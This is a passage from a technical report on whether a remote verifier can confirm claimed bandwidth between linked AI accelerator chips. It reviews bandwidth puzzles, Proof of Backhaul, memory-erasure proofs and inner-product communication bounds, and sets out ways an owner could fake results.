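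A single round can still miss a bottleneck. The chips might be in two groups of 36, with a fast switch in each group and a slow connection between them. If the verifier pairs every chip with another in its own group, no data crosses the slow connection. In an average round, about 18 of the 36 pairs would cross it, so a connection with room for 18 pairs would often look adequate. The verifier would find the connection's limit by pairing every chip with one in the other group. Since the owner may not reveal the true layout, the verifier should try many different pairings, not just the 71 rounds that test every pair once.

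An owner could also reuse equipment by moving it. Connecting every pair of 72 chips with a separate cable takes 2,556 cables, but an owner who falsely claimed to have done this could pass the tests one at a time by moving a single cable between them. If the verifier tested the pairs in rounds, 36 at a time, the owner would need at least 36 cables and would have to rearrange them 70 times. This would be impractical by hand if each round started immediately after the last and the verifier revealed its pairs only at the start, though a software-controlled switch might make the changes quickly enough. To check that a chip has fast links to several others at the same time, the verifier would have to load those links together.

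The owner may also have fewer chips than it claims. If the verifier can't tell one chip from another and tests one pair at a time, two chips can answer for all 72. Douceur's argument excludes parties that have a direct physical link to the verifier, because the link already identifies them. An inspector who attaches a cable to each chip can count them, but a verifier that sends its challenges over the owner's network can't. Even a full round of 36 pairs shows only that 72 chips' worth of bandwidth was present at that moment. If the owner has declared a second cluster elsewhere and the verifier tests it a week later, the owner could have moved the same chips there by then, so the verifier would have to test both clusters at once.

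## What has been achieved when sender and receiver collude?

Researchers outside Tor have limited what colluding senders and receivers can gain, but only when the colluders don't control everything. Bandwidth puzzles, from 2009, make file-sharing peers prove that they hold the content they claim to have received from one another. The puzzles work if the colluders don't already have copies of the content and can't compute much faster than honest peers. Proof of Backhaul, from 2024, measures a connection's bandwidth by having many senders send data over it, and most of the senders must be honest. Someone who owns both linked chips could break all of these conditions.

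### Credit for transfers that never took place

File-sharing and video-streaming systems can use fewer servers if their users, or peers, pass content to one another. Some systems reward peers for what they upload. If Alice says she sent Bob a file and Bob confirms it, Alice gets the credit even if no data moved. Two Tor relays can vouch for each other's false reports in much the same way.

Reiter, Sekar and colleagues (2009), in *Making Peer-Assisted Content Distribution Robust to Collusion Using Bandwidth Puzzles*, consider it impossible on today's internet for a third party to check whether a particular transfer between two colluders took place. They instead test whether Bob has the file.

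If Bob were asked only for a few bits of the file, he could forward the question to Alice and pass on her answer, and both messages would be tiny compared with the file. Reiter and colleagues therefore make each question slow to answer, even for someone with the file, and question Alice and Bob at the same time, for the reason Douceur gave for testing identities simultaneously. Alice can't answer Bob's question for him if the deadline leaves her time only for her own.

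### How a puzzle works

The verifier needs its own copy of the content, which has n bits. In a live broadcast, the server that sends out the video can be the verifier. A puzzle has five steps:

1. The verifier picks a random key. Anyone with the key can expand it into the same L lists, each naming k random positions in the content.
2. The verifier chooses one list at random, reads the bits at its positions and hashes them. A hash function turns any input into a short string from which nobody can feasibly work out the input.
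3. It sends a key and a hash to every peer that claims to have the content, all at the same time. Each peer gets a different puzzle.
4. The peer goes through its lists one by one, reading and hashing the bits, until it finds the list that gives the verifier's hash.
5. It returns a second, different hash of the same bits. The verifier accepts a correct answer that arrives before the deadline.

*A New Bound on the Performance of the Bandwidth Puzzle* (Zhang, 2012) gives a miniature example. The content is 00110101, and the three lists of positions are 6-4-8-1, 2-3-7-4 and 3-4-6-4, which give the bits 1110, 0101 and 1111. The example uses parity instead of a real hash, and parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The verifier has chosen the first list, so it sends a 1, and a peer with the content finds that only the first list matches. A peer that lacks the bit at position 4 can't work out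 the parity of the first two lists, so it can't tell which of them is right.

With a real hash, a peer with missing bits can try every combination of them, but each missing bit doubles the work, so twenty missing bits mean about a million attempts for a single list.

The verifier prepares only one list per puzzle, while the peer must try about half of the L lists on average. This lets one verifier challenge thousands of peers. In a test by Reiter and colleagues, an ordinary computer sent puzzles to 10,050 clients within 450 milliseconds while streaming video to 50 of them.

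### How much data colluders must receive

Colluders have better options than sending every puzzle to Alice. For example, they could each download a different part of the content and divide the lists according to who holds which bits. Reiter and colleagues proved that whatever strategy they use, with suitable settings and a fixed number of colluders, each colluder must receive on average an amount of data roughly proportional to the size of the content. This holds even if they obtained a small part of the content before the puzzles arrived.

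The guarantee is weaker for content of practical size. With the settings Reiter and colleagues chose, a puzzle for every 520 kilobytes of content is enough to catch half of a group of five colluders. For a group of fifty, each puzzle has to cover about 4 megabytes. They noted that their limit was loose and that the puzzles would do better than the guarantee.

Zhang, who was also an author of the first paper, later tightened the analysis. The main term in the 2009 limit grew with the square of the number of colluders, so the limit said little about large groups. Zhang proved instead that the total amount of data they need grows in proportion to their number. Suppose a group has to solve P puzzles and each member can compute q hashes before the deadline. Leaving out some small corrections, the group must receive on average at least

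n × P(L + 1)/(2q) bits.

Solving P puzzles takes P(L + 1)/2 hashes on average. One member can compute only q hashes, so the group needs at least P(L + 1)/(2q) members working at full speed. A member working at full speed goes through so many lists that it needs nearly all of the content.

Colluders can come close to this minimum by having a few members download everything and solve the puzzles for the whole group, while the others receive nothing. In Zhang's numerical example, each peer has time before the deadline to compute twice as many hashes as its puzzles could require at most. For content of 10 million bits, the minimum under the full formula is about 21% of the content per colluder, and this strategy uses about 25%. A group of 100 could therefore claim 100 copies after receiving about 25, an inflation factor of 4.

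Shortening the deadline to the longest time a puzzle can take would reduce the factor to 2. An unlucky honest peer has to try all L lists, whereas colluders who pool their puzzles try about L/2 per puzzle on average. If every peer had many puzzles to solve, luck would matter less and the verifier could shorten the deadline further, at the risk of failing a few honest peers.

### What the puzzles depend on

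Differences in computing speed weaken the puzzles, because the deadline must give the slowest honest peer enough time. Reiter and colleagues compared five types of computer and excluded the two slowest as unfit for live video. The fastest of the remaining three could solve about seven puzzles in the time the slowest needed to reliably solve one, so its owner could claim seven times the true amount of data. They suggested puzzles limited by memory speed, which varies less between computers, but left this to future work.

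The verifier also has to allow more time when packets are lost. An honest peer that is missing a few bits of a video stream has to try the possible values. At a packet loss of 2%, Reiter and colleagues recommended doubling the deadline, which also gives colluders twice as long.

The content must be incompressible, or Alice could send Bob a much smaller version. It must also be new to the colluders. Zhang imagines Alice copying old content onto DVDs for friends in the same building, who could then solve their puzzles without using the network. Even peers that have left the system can secretly solve puzzles for others if they kept the content. Live video suits the scheme because nobody has it in advance and it soon becomes useless for new puzzles.

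A failed puzzle doesn't show for certain who cheated either. Alice, the one with the content, might solve Bob's puzzle and miss the deadline for her own.

Reiter and colleagues also simulated a streaming system with 100 honest clients and ten attackers, each with 19 fake identities. The puzzles kept the honest clients' video quality close to its level without an attack, and more than halved the attackers' median quality. However, they assumed that a fake identity would solve a puzzle 10% of the time, so the simulation shows how useful effective puzzles would be but doesn't test how often colluders could beat them.

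Puzzles are limited as a measure of bandwidth mainly because they test whether a peer has the data, not which connection delivered it. In the streaming tests, each puzzle covered about 1 megabyte, which the video stream delivered in about 11 seconds. A peer that keeps solving such puzzles must be receiving new data at a substantial fraction of the stream's rate.

### A speed test with untrusted senders

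*Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) ties the measurement to a particular connection and allows for collusion between the party being tested and some of the senders. It is designed for wireless networks that pay people to run access points at home, and it tests whether an access point's backhaul, its own connection to the internet, is as fast as the owner claims.

FlashFlow solves a similar problem with measuring machines that the verifier trusts. In Proof of Backhaul, almost anyone can supply a measuring machine, called a challenger, and each challenger needs only a fraction of the prover's bandwidth. Some may secretly work for the prover or for its competitors. The verifier decides how many corrupt challengers it will tolerate, f out of n, and the test then runs as follows:

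1. The verifier picks n challengers at random and gives them a start time and a random message.
2. Each challenger signs the message together with a sequence number, once for each of its k packets. The signatures fill the whole packet, so the prover can't make up packets or predict part of their contents.
3. The challengers send their packets so that they reach the prover's connection at the same time and fill it.
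4. The prover waits for (n − f)k packets, which is as many as the honest challengers can supply by themselves.
5. It hashes the packets from each challenger and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. This means hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, the root. Each challenger gets a signed receipt with its own hash and the root.
6. The challenger stops its clock when the receipt arrives, and subtracts the travel time that it measured before the test.
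7. The prover then tells each challenger which of its packets arrived, and sends the few hashes that connect the challenger's own hash to the root. With eight challengers, three hashes are enough. The challenger checks them and reports its time and number of packets to the verifier.
8. The verifier divides the total number of bits by the median time and multiplies the result by a correction factor.

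The root commits the prover to a set of packets before the prover has to show which ones they were. Each honest challenger can check its own part without relying on data from a corrupt challenger.

The median protects against false times as long as most reports are honest. Corrupt challengers may never report, so the verifier can't wait for more than n − f reports, of which up to f may be false. Honest reports are in the majority only if f is less than half of n − f, which means f is less than a third of n. Sheng and colleagues show that the verifier can tolerate corruption of almost half the challengers if it has a reliable timer and records a zero for every report that fails to arrive.

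### Withholding, rushing and the correction

In a withholding attack, corrupt challengers send late or not at all, so that the connection looks slow. A competitor or a customer hoping for a lower price might want this. The remedy is for each challenger to send fast enough that the honest ones can fill the connection by themselves. The prover can then finish after (n − f)k packets.

In a rushing attack, corrupt challengers help the prover look fast by sending it their packets along another path, so the packets take up no time on the connection being tested. The challengers could even give the prover their signing keys and let it produce the packets itself. Sheng and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the colluders have side links of unlimited speed.

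The correction factor follows from how much data can bypass the tested connection. Let θ be the connection's true bandwidth and b the number of bits in a packet.

1. The prover needs (n − f)k packets to finish.
2. At most fk of them come from corrupt challengers and can arrive some other way.
3. The other (n − 2f)k must cross the connection, which takes at least (n − 2f)kb/θ seconds.
4. The verifier counts (n − f)kb bits in that time, so its uncorrected estimate can be as high as θ × (n − f)/(n − 2f).

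Multiplying by (n − 2f)/(n − f) brings this back to θ. If β = f/n is the corrupt fraction, the correction factor is

(1 − 2β)/(1 − β).

With ten challengers, two of them corrupt, the prover needs eight challengers' worth of packets. It gets two by the side path and six through the connection. The uncorrected estimate is therefore 8/6, or about 1.33, times the true bandwidth, so the verifier multiplies it by 6/8, or 0.75.

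The verifier can't see whether anyone rushed packets, so it has to apply the correction to honest provers too:

| Corrupt fraction β that the verifier allows for | Inflation factor without the correction | Result for an honest 1,000 Mbit/s connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 Mbit/s |
| 10% | 1.13 | 889 Mbit/s |
| 20% | 1.33 | 750 Mbit/s |
| 33% | 2 | 500 Mbit/s |
| 40% (with a timer) | 3 | 333 Mbit/s |
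| 50% | no limit | 0 |

Sheng and colleagues also adapted the protocol to other assumptions. If the challengers generate their packets from a secret seed instead of signing them, a corrupt challenger can later deny having sent them, and the honest prover's result for β = 20% drops from 75% of its bandwidth to 50%. If the colluders have no side links to the prover, several challengers can sign each packet in turn, so a single corrupt one can't give the prover everything it needs to forge the packet. This could raise the result considerably, but the published example allows a 50% chance of error per run, so the verifier would have to repeat the test.

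### The test at 1,000 Mbit/s

Sheng and colleagues measured a 1,000 Mbit/s connection with ten challengers that each sent 100 Mbit/s. The test lasted about 100 milliseconds, used 13.75 megabytes, and involved no attack. The measured bandwidth was 921 Mbit/s. Measurement errors, including the 10 milliseconds that the prover needed to compute its hashes, caused the 79 Mbit/s shortfall. The correction for β = 0.2 removed another 230 Mbit/s, leaving a guaranteed bandwidth of 691 Mbit/s.

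The attack experiments used slower connections, with two corrupt challengers out of ten. On a 250 Mbit/s connection, rushing raised the measured bandwidth to 331 Mbit/s, and the correction brought it down to 249. Under a withholding attack, the connection's measured bandwidth was 241 and its guaranteed bandwidth was 181. These results agree closely with the theory, but they cover only the attacks the correction was designed for.

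The guarantee of 691 Mbit/s also depends on perfect timing and no lost packets. An appendix gives a smaller correction factor for real networks. With two corrupt challengers out of ten and up to 10% of packets lost, the factor starts at 0.725 instead of 0.75. The verifier must then subtract the largest possible timing error as a fraction of the time a challenger spends sending. If the error could reach 10 milliseconds and a challenger sent for 100 milliseconds, the factor would be 0.625, and 921 Mbit/s would become 576.

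A dishonest prover can create a timing error on purpose. The challengers measure the travel time with pings, short messages that the prover echoes, and subtract it from the total time. If the prover delays its echoes, they subtract too much. Suppose a transfer should take 100 milliseconds, but rushing shortens it to 75. If the prover also delays its echoes by 25 milliseconds, the challengers record only 50. Their bandwidth estimate is then twice the true value, and it is still 1.5 times the true value after they correct for rushing.

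Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using only nearby challengers, with a one-way travel time of at most 10 to 15 milliseconds, and a long enough test. The upper limit still allows a 25-millisecond delay if the true round trip takes less than 5 milliseconds, but in a one-second test that delay would inflate the corrected result by only about 3%.

A longer test would also be less exposed to bursts. Sheng and colleagues expect internet providers' burst allowances to be small compared with the data sent, but even a one-second burst would outlast a 100-millisecond test.

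### From research to a product

All seven authors worked at Witness Chain when they did this research, and the company develops the method as a commercial service. Anyone can check the proofs, but this commercial interest is a reason to want independent researchers to attack the working system.

DAWN, a company that lets households sell internet access to their neighbours, said in *Proof of Bandwidth Validation* (2024) that it was building Witness Chain's test into its routers and would run it at random intervals. People who install DAWN's browser extension serve as challengers, alongside nodes from other networks. Blockcast's *Challenge Coordination* describes backhaul tests for machines that deliver online content, whose challengers can come from other networks through Witness Chain. Witness Chain's documentation lists its bandwidth testers as in "Active Development".

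DAWN acknowledges that security depends on nobody controlling a significant share of the nodes. A browser extension makes that hard to ensure. DAWN (2024) invited people to download the extension and create an account, and offered rewards for staying connected and referring others. Unless something else prevents it, one person could open many accounts and wait for the random selection to pick several of them.

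Choosing a small group of challengers at random is risky even if only a modest share of accounts is corrupt. If 20% of a large pool is corrupt, a random group of ten contains more than two corrupt challengers about 32% of the time. If all the corrupt challengers favoured the prover, the correction for β = 0.2 would be too small in those tests. With 100 challengers and a correction for β = 0.3, the correction would be too small in fewer than 1% of tests, but an honest prover would get credit for only 57% of its bandwidth.

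### Two chips, one owner

A bandwidth puzzle would not prove that data had crossed the link between two chips, A and B. The verifier would send fresh random data to A, wait for A to pass it to B over the link, and then give both chips a puzzle. But the data reaches A through the owner's equipment, which can copy it to B on the way in. As with Zhang's DVDs, both chips would then have the content before the link had carried any of it.

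Letting A generate the data wouldn't help. The verifier needs a copy to prepare the puzzles, so the data would have to come from a short seed that both the verifier and A know. The owner could then give B the seed.

The computing assumption also fails, because the owner may have other chips that the verifier doesn't know about, and these could solve both puzzles. This could happen even if the owner declared two identical chips and the verifier set a tight deadline based on how fast they should be.

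Proof of Backhaul guarantees nothing once half the senders are corrupt. The only sender on the link between A and B is one of the owner's chips, so the corrupt fraction is 100%. Honest challengers elsewhere could send signed packets to A or B, but they would be measuring the connection into the building. In a group of 72 chips, 71 could act as challengers for the last one, but their owner could load all 71 signing keys onto the receiving chip and have it produce the packets itself.

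## What can a test prove when one party owns both chips?

A remote test can show what an owner's combined equipment can do, but not that the result depended on a particular link. As with bandwidth puzzles, the owner can copy data meant for one chip to the other, or have a third machine answer for both. Harder questions block some of these shortcuts, and researchers have proved how much memory or traffic is needed to answer them. But their proofs concern malware, location or abstract players exchanging messages, and each assumes something about the equipment that a remote verifier can't check. The attacks and calculations for two linked chips are inferences from that work, not published results.

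### The simplest test

Suppose an owner claims that a link carries 1 terabit per second from chip A to chip B. In fact, the only connection between them is a network cable that carries 10 gigabits per second. The verifier is in another city and reaches both chips over the owner's network. It runs the test in four steps:

1. It sends 100 gigabits of data, X, to A and waits until A confirms that everything has arrived.
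2. It starts its clock and sends B a question about X.
3. B fetches X from A and works out the answer.
4. The verifier accepts a correct answer if it arrives within 0.2 seconds.

At the claimed rate, X crosses the link in 0.1 seconds, leaving another 0.1 seconds before the deadline for everything else. Over the cable, X takes 10 seconds. An owner using the cable would therefore be easy to catch if B had to fetch X after the question arrived.

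The clock starts only after the verifier has delivered X, because the verifier's connection is probably much slower than the link. Delivering X at 10 gigabits per second takes 10 seconds, so a clock that included this time would mostly measure the delivery.

The owner has at least five ways to pass without the claimed link:

1. Regenerate the data at B. To save bandwidth, the verifier might send A only a short seed, from which a pseudorandom generator produces the 100 gigabits. The owner gives B the same seed.
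2. Keep a copy at B. If the verifier sends all 100 gigabits, the owner's router can forward every packet to both chips. This only has to be as fast as the verifier's delivery, so B has all of X by the time A confirms receipt.
3. Send a digest. If the question asks for a hash of X, A can compute the hash and send B 32 bytes. The verifier might add a random number to the question so that A can't prepare the hash, but B can forward the number to A and get the hash back. That takes 64 bytes in total.
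4. Use another route. The data can travel through the host computers, or over several network cables side by side. Ten cables with 100 gigabits per second each would match the claimed rate.
5. Let one machine answer for both chips. To the verifier, A and B are only addresses on the owner's network. If both addresses lead to the same machine, X never has to leave it.

Using another route does less harm than the other four shortcuts. If ten cables bring the data to B at the claimed rate, the two chips can work together about as fast as the owner said, which may satisfy a verifier that cares only about that speed. With the other shortcuts, the chips may have no fast connection at all.

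### Counting the bits that must arrive

To answer a question correctly, B must receive at least as many bits as the entropy of the answer, given the data B already holds. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a string that is equally likely to be any of 2^h possibilities has h bits of entropy.

Let Z be the required answer, M everything B holds when the clock starts (plus the question), and W everything B then receives from the owner's other equipment. If B always answers correctly, M and W together determine Z. It follows that

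H(Z | M) ≤ H(W | M) ≤ H(W) ≤ length of W in bits,

where H(Z | M) is the uncertainty that remains about Z for someone who knows M. Henderson-Frost (2009), in *An Information Complexity Approach to the Inner Product Problem*, uses the same kind of argument for two players who exchange messages. The length of their conversation is at least its entropy, which is at least the information it reveals about either player's data.

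B is unlikely to pass by guessing the bits it didn't receive. Suppose 2^h answers are equally likely and B receives only c bits. B can receive 2^c possible messages and gives one answer to each, so it can produce at most 2^c of the 2^h answers. Its chance of passing is therefore at most 2^(c − h). If B is 20 bits short, it passes at most about once in a million attempts.

With a 32-byte seed, the rule guarantees almost nothing. B already has the generator's program and lacks only the seed, so its uncertainty about the whole stream is at most 256 bits, however long the stream is. In the example, the slow cable could carry the 256-bit seed in 26 nanoseconds, replacing a 100-gigabit stream that is 390 million times as long. A slower generator wouldn't help, because B can run it at the same time as A, before the clock starts.

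The verifier can prevent this by sending fresh random data instead of the seed. It can generate the data from a secret key instead of storing it, as Mathewson suggested for FlashFlow. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues note in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) that with a key, the guarantee holds only against someone with limited computing power. The verifier still has to send the whole stream.

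Fresh data leaves two problems. First, if B must return all of X, the rule requires 100 gigabits to reach B, but B then needs an outside connection as fast as the claimed link to send them to the verifier before the deadline. If the verifier accepts a 256-bit answer instead, the rule requires only 256 bits to reach B. Second, if B received a copy of X during the delivery, M already contains the answer and the rule doesn't require any bits to reach B.

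### Leaving no room for a copy

B can't keep a copy of X if its memory is already full. A proof of secure erasure fills a device's memory with random data and checks that it stays full. Security researchers developed it to remove malware from small devices, since the random data leaves no room for malware. A proof of space is similar, but is meant to show that someone has set aside a certain amount of storage.

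Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, analyse a simple method:

1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, divided into m blocks of w bits. The device keeps only a little extra room for the program that stores and fetches them.
2. The verifier asks for one block, chosen at random, and times the reply.
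3. It repeats this r times, choosing independently each time.
4. It accepts if every block is correct and every reply came within a set time.

The proof is another counting argument. If a device keeps y bits of its memory for something else, the rest can hold only one in 2^y of the possible contents, so for almost all random data at least one block must be wrong. When y is at least m + w, Bursuc and colleagues prove that the device passes with a probability of at most

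(1 − d/m)^r + m(m + 1)/2^w, where d = (y − m − w + 1)/w, rounded up.

For example, a memory of 16 megabytes might consist of a million blocks of 128 bits:

| Memory kept for something else | Chance of passing 100 questions by leaving out blocks | Proven limit for 100 questions | Proven limit for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 80% | 11% |
| 2% | 13% | 29% | 0.0005% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% | practically zero |

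So a hundred questions are enough to catch a device that withholds 5% of its memory, but one that withholds much less than 1% would usually pass. Compression doesn't get around this. Brody and colleagues give a related result, originally from Nisan and Zuckerman. If someone stores a random string in a fixed fraction of its length, their chance of correctly giving the bits at t random positions becomes negligible as t grows.

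The proof by Bursuc and colleagues covers repeated questions about the same stored data. Because the verifier chooses each block independently, earlier questions don't help the device predict later ones, and the memory contents that are best for one question are best for all of them. But the proof limits only how much memory the device can withhold. If B lacks a block and fetches it from A, only 128 bits need to cross the link.

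Sending enough data to fill the memory can take a long time, so Bursuc and colleagues also designed a version that starts from a short seed. The device uses the seed to compute a long series of hashes, many of which depend on earlier ones, and stores the results. A device that has discarded some of them takes too long to recompute them when asked. The proof uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as perfectly random. This design solves the seed problem for memory but not for links, because B can still compute everything from a seed of a few bytes.

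Helpers are a more serious difficulty, because if another device can answer the questions, the method proves nothing about the device under test. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) reports that every software-based protocol up to 2019 assumed the device had no such help, which would require jamming its radio or putting it in a shielded cage. Bursuc and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the helper is too far away to help between a question and the deadline for its answer. The helper may have unlimited memory and computing power and may communicate freely with the device between questions.

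An owner's two linked chips are much too close together for timing to reveal whether one is helping the other. The owner itself says that A can send data to B extremely fast. Even the 10-gigabit cable transmits a 128-bit block in 13 nanoseconds, and the delay within a building adds perhaps a few microseconds. The verifier's messages take milliseconds to reach another city and back, and the time varies, so the verifier can't tell whether B stored a block or fetched it from the next room. Bursuc and colleagues also assume that the verifier can identify the device in some other way, such as by looking at it.

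The verifier could fill A and B with different data at the same time and challenge both. If both pass, the owner has at least that much memory somewhere nearby, but that memory may be in an undeclared machine, and B may have plenty of room for a copy of X.

### A question that depends on both chips' data

Short answers normally allow A to send a digest, but some questions have one-bit answers that still take an enormous amount of traffic to work out. The standard example is the inner product of two long random vectors. The verifier gives A a vector x of n bits and gives B a vector y of the same length. It asks for

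x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ, counted modulo 2.

In other words, the chips must compute whether the number of positions where both vectors have a 1 is even or odd. With x = 1011 and y = 1101, both have a 1 at the first and fourth positions, so the count is even and the answer is 0. Changing the last bit of x would change the answer to 1. A can't determine which of its bits affect the answer without y, and B likewise needs x.

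A can always send B the whole vector, and if the answer must never be wrong, Henderson-Frost notes that the chips can't manage with fewer than n bits. Allowing errors saves very little. If the chips exchange c bits in total, in both directions and including the answer, their chance of being right is at most

1/2 + 1/2 × 2^(−(n − c)/2).

For vectors of a million bits, chips that exchange 20 bits fewer than a million are right at most 50.05% of the time, barely better than guessing.

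The proof of this limit uses a table with a row for every possible x, a column for every possible y, and the answer in each cell. The inputs that produce any given conversation between the chips form a rectangle, meaning all the cells where some set of rows meets some set of columns, because each chip's messages depend only on its own vector and the messages it has received. In this table, any large rectangle contains almost equal numbers of zeros and ones. Short conversations leave large rectangles, so whichever answer the chips give is wrong about half the time.

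Henderson-Frost quotes the limit as n − O(log(1/δ)) bits, with δ as the error rate. That can't be right for error rates near a half, because the chips could achieve those by tossing a coin, with no traffic between them. The formula makes sense if δ is the margin by which the chips beat a coin toss.

Chor and Goldreich showed in *Unbiased Bits From Sources of Weak Randomness and Probabilistic Communication Complexity* (1984, journal version 1988) that for most functions of two inputs, the necessary traffic grows in proportion to the length of the inputs, even if the players may make many errors. They also studied strings that are only partly unpredictable, which is relevant if B already knows something about x. If B has s bits of information about x before y arrives, those bits count as if A had sent them earlier, so the chips still have to exchange about n − s bits.

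A one-bit answer is easy to guess, but larger numbers solve this. Brody and colleagues use vectors whose entries are m-bit numbers in a finite field, a system of arithmetic in which division works and results never get longer than m bits. The answer also has m bits, so a blind guess has a 1 in 2^m chance of being right. They prove that someone who sees the players' messages learns almost nothing about the answer unless the messages' total length is at least some fixed fraction of the vectors' length, but they don't calculate that fraction.

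The inner product removes the advantage of sending a digest, but it doesn't show which way the data went. B could send y to A instead. The chips can also split the work: A sends the first half of x while B sends the second half of y, and each chip computes the sum for the half it receives. On a link that carries data in both directions at once, this takes half as long, so a verifier that treated the result as a one-way rate would calculate twice the link's true speed.

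The proof also assumes that x reaches only A and y reaches only B, but the owner's router can send both vectors to a single machine, which computes the answer alone. Sending the seeds instead of the vectors would make this even easier.

Timing is a problem even if the owner keeps the vectors apart. The chips can add up the inner product entry by entry as the data arrives, which Brody and colleagues consider useful because an honest device then needs very little memory. If the verifier delivers 100 gigabits to each chip over 10 seconds, the slow cable can carry x to B over the same 10 seconds, and the answer is ready almost as soon as the delivery ends. The proof correctly shows that 100 gigabits had to move, but they moved at only 10 gigabits per second. The verifier can't use fresh vectors alone to force traffic faster than it can supply the data.

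### Asking again about the same data

To test a link that is faster than the verifier's own connection, the verifier would have to send the vectors slowly and then ask short questions that each force the chips to exchange the data again. None of the proofs above covers such a test for the inner product.

Henderson-Frost does prove a result for many inner products together. To get all k inner products of n-bit vectors right with an error rate below about 0.5%, the chips need more than nk/64 bits. For ten pairs of million-bit vectors, that is more than 156,250 bits, far below the 10 million one would expect. But the result holds only for separate, independent pairs of vectors, and the verifier would have to deliver each pair.

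With stored vectors, repeating a question adds no traffic because B can store the answer. Sending many questions at once doesn't add traffic either, because B can calculate all the answers while x passes through once. To make x pass through again, each question has to be new and arrive after B has answered the previous one, and B must have no room to store x in between.

Even these precautions can fail. Suppose the verifier fills A with x and B with y, and each question is a short seed that both chips expand into weights r₁, r₂ and so on. B must return the weighted sum

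r₁x₁y₁ + r₂x₂y₂ + … + rₙxₙyₙ.

While the vectors arrive, the owner sends x to B over the slow cable. B multiplies each pair of entries and stores the product z_i = x_i × y_i in place of y_i. B can then answer every weighted question from its own memory. If the verifier checks whether B still has y_i, B fetches the single number x_i from A and divides z_i by it to recover y_i.

In ordinary numbers, let x be (2, 5) and y be (3, 4). B stores (6, 20). If the weights are 10 and 1, B returns 10 × 6 + 20 = 80, which is correct. If the verifier asks for the second entry of y, B gets the 5 from A and returns 20/5 = 4. Both memories are full and every answer is right, but hardly anything crosses the link after the delivery. B could not divide by an entry of zero, but zeros are very rare if each entry is a random 64-bit number.

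The verifier could block this trick by pairing the entries of x and y in a new random order for every question, so that B can't compute the products in advance. This may well force the chips to exchange most of the data each time, if their memories are full and no other machine helps. But that is a conjecture, and a verifier should not rely on it without a proof.

### The whole system and the single link

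A distant verifier's only evidence is the content and timing of the messages it sends and receives. If two arrangements of equipment would produce the same messages at the same times, the verifier can't tell them apart, whatever it asks. An owner with one machine that can hold all the data and answer in time can therefore use it instead of two linked chips without being detected.

Some owners wouldn't need such a machine. Suppose an owner has declared that A and B share a fast link, but B is working in an undeclared cluster across town. If the owner has another pair of chips, C and D, that do share a fast link, it can direct the verifier's challenges to them, and they would pass the inner-product test without any faking. As with Douceur's false identities, the verifier could make this harder by testing all the declared links at once, but the owner could still use any spare pair.

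Research on proving a device's location has a formal result of this kind. According to Brody and colleagues, Chandran and others showed that no protocol can prove a device's position to distant verifiers without extra assumptions, because several colluding devices placed around the position can always imitate a device there. A version on a straight line shows why. Two verifiers, one at each end, send messages that meet at the claimed position at time T, and the device there must reply at once with an answer that depends on both. A cheater with no device at that position puts one helper 300 metres to its left and another 300 metres to its right.

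Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so each helper receives the message from its own side one microsecond before T. Each forwards a copy to the other, 600 metres away, and the copies arrive one microsecond after T. An honest reply from the middle would have passed the helpers at that same moment, so each helper can work out the answer and send it to the nearer verifier on time. The verifiers receive everything they expected, although nobody is at the claimed position.

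Chandran and colleagues avoided this result by assuming that the verifiers send strings too long for the helpers to store or forward in full. The equivalent for chips would be a limit on the memory of every machine the owner has. If no single machine could hold more than half of the test data, at least two would have to cooperate, and answering the right questions might require heavy traffic between them. The verifier would then know that a fast connection existed somewhere in the owner's system. But ordinary servers can have more memory than an accelerator, and a distant verifier could not tell whether the owner had one.

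*Individual Cryptography* (Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej, 2023) seems to contradict the claim that remote tests can't look inside a system. It describes how to prove that a single machine knows an entire message, rather than several machines each knowing a part. The prover has to complete a task that one machine can finish in time but several machines can't if they keep their parts secret from one another. This reveals something about how the data is distributed, but only that it is all in one place. A link test has to prove that data moved between two places, and an owner could pass the single-machine test by letting one machine answer for both chips.

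A remote test can prove more about a particular link if someone has already inspected the rest of the equipment. Suppose an inspector has confirmed which machine is B, that B held no copy of the data, and that all other routes into B carry at most 100 gigabits per second together. If B then passes a test that requires data to reach it at 1,000 gigabits per second, the claimed link must have carried at least 900. The counting rule gives the total, and the inspection lets the verifier subtract the other routes. Keys built into the chips could help identify them, but a signature from B doesn't prove that B did the work.

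Proposals for verifying AI clusters also draw their boundaries around whole systems or depend on equipment that someone can check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the connection between a data centre and the outside world rather than on individual accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would have special devices confirm how they are connected, so that an operator could prove, for example, that none had been moved to another site. For their groups of chips with slow outside connections, Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment with a physical switch that sets the limit to either about 1 megabit or 400 gigabits per second, so that an inspector can see which setting is in use.

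## What would the test require at accelerator speeds?

A verifier can't send data fast enough to fill a modern accelerator link, so it has to load the data into the chips first and then time the transfer between them. Transferring 100 gigabytes takes about 0.1 seconds over the link and 1.6 seconds through the host computer, a difference that even a verifier in another city can measure. The difference is much smaller if the owner has a faster route around the link, such as several network cards working together. The chips probably have enough computing power to compute an answer the verifier can check at link speed, although published hashing rates are far lower.

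### Rates for one direction and for both

The examples so far used a link of 1 terabit per second, which is 125 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Real links are several times faster. NVIDIA lists 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth per chip for its Hopper generation and 1,800 GB/s for the next one, Blackwell.

These figures add the two directions together. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a study of the NVIDIA library that lets GPUs read and write one another's memory, gives 900 GB/s in each direction for a Blackwell chip, as does SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. A verifier that mistook 1,800 GB/s for the one-way rate would expect 100 gigabytes to cross in 0.056 seconds and would fail every honest chip, because the transfer takes at least 0.111 seconds. The higher figure applies only if the chips can split the work and send data both ways at once, as they can with the inner product.

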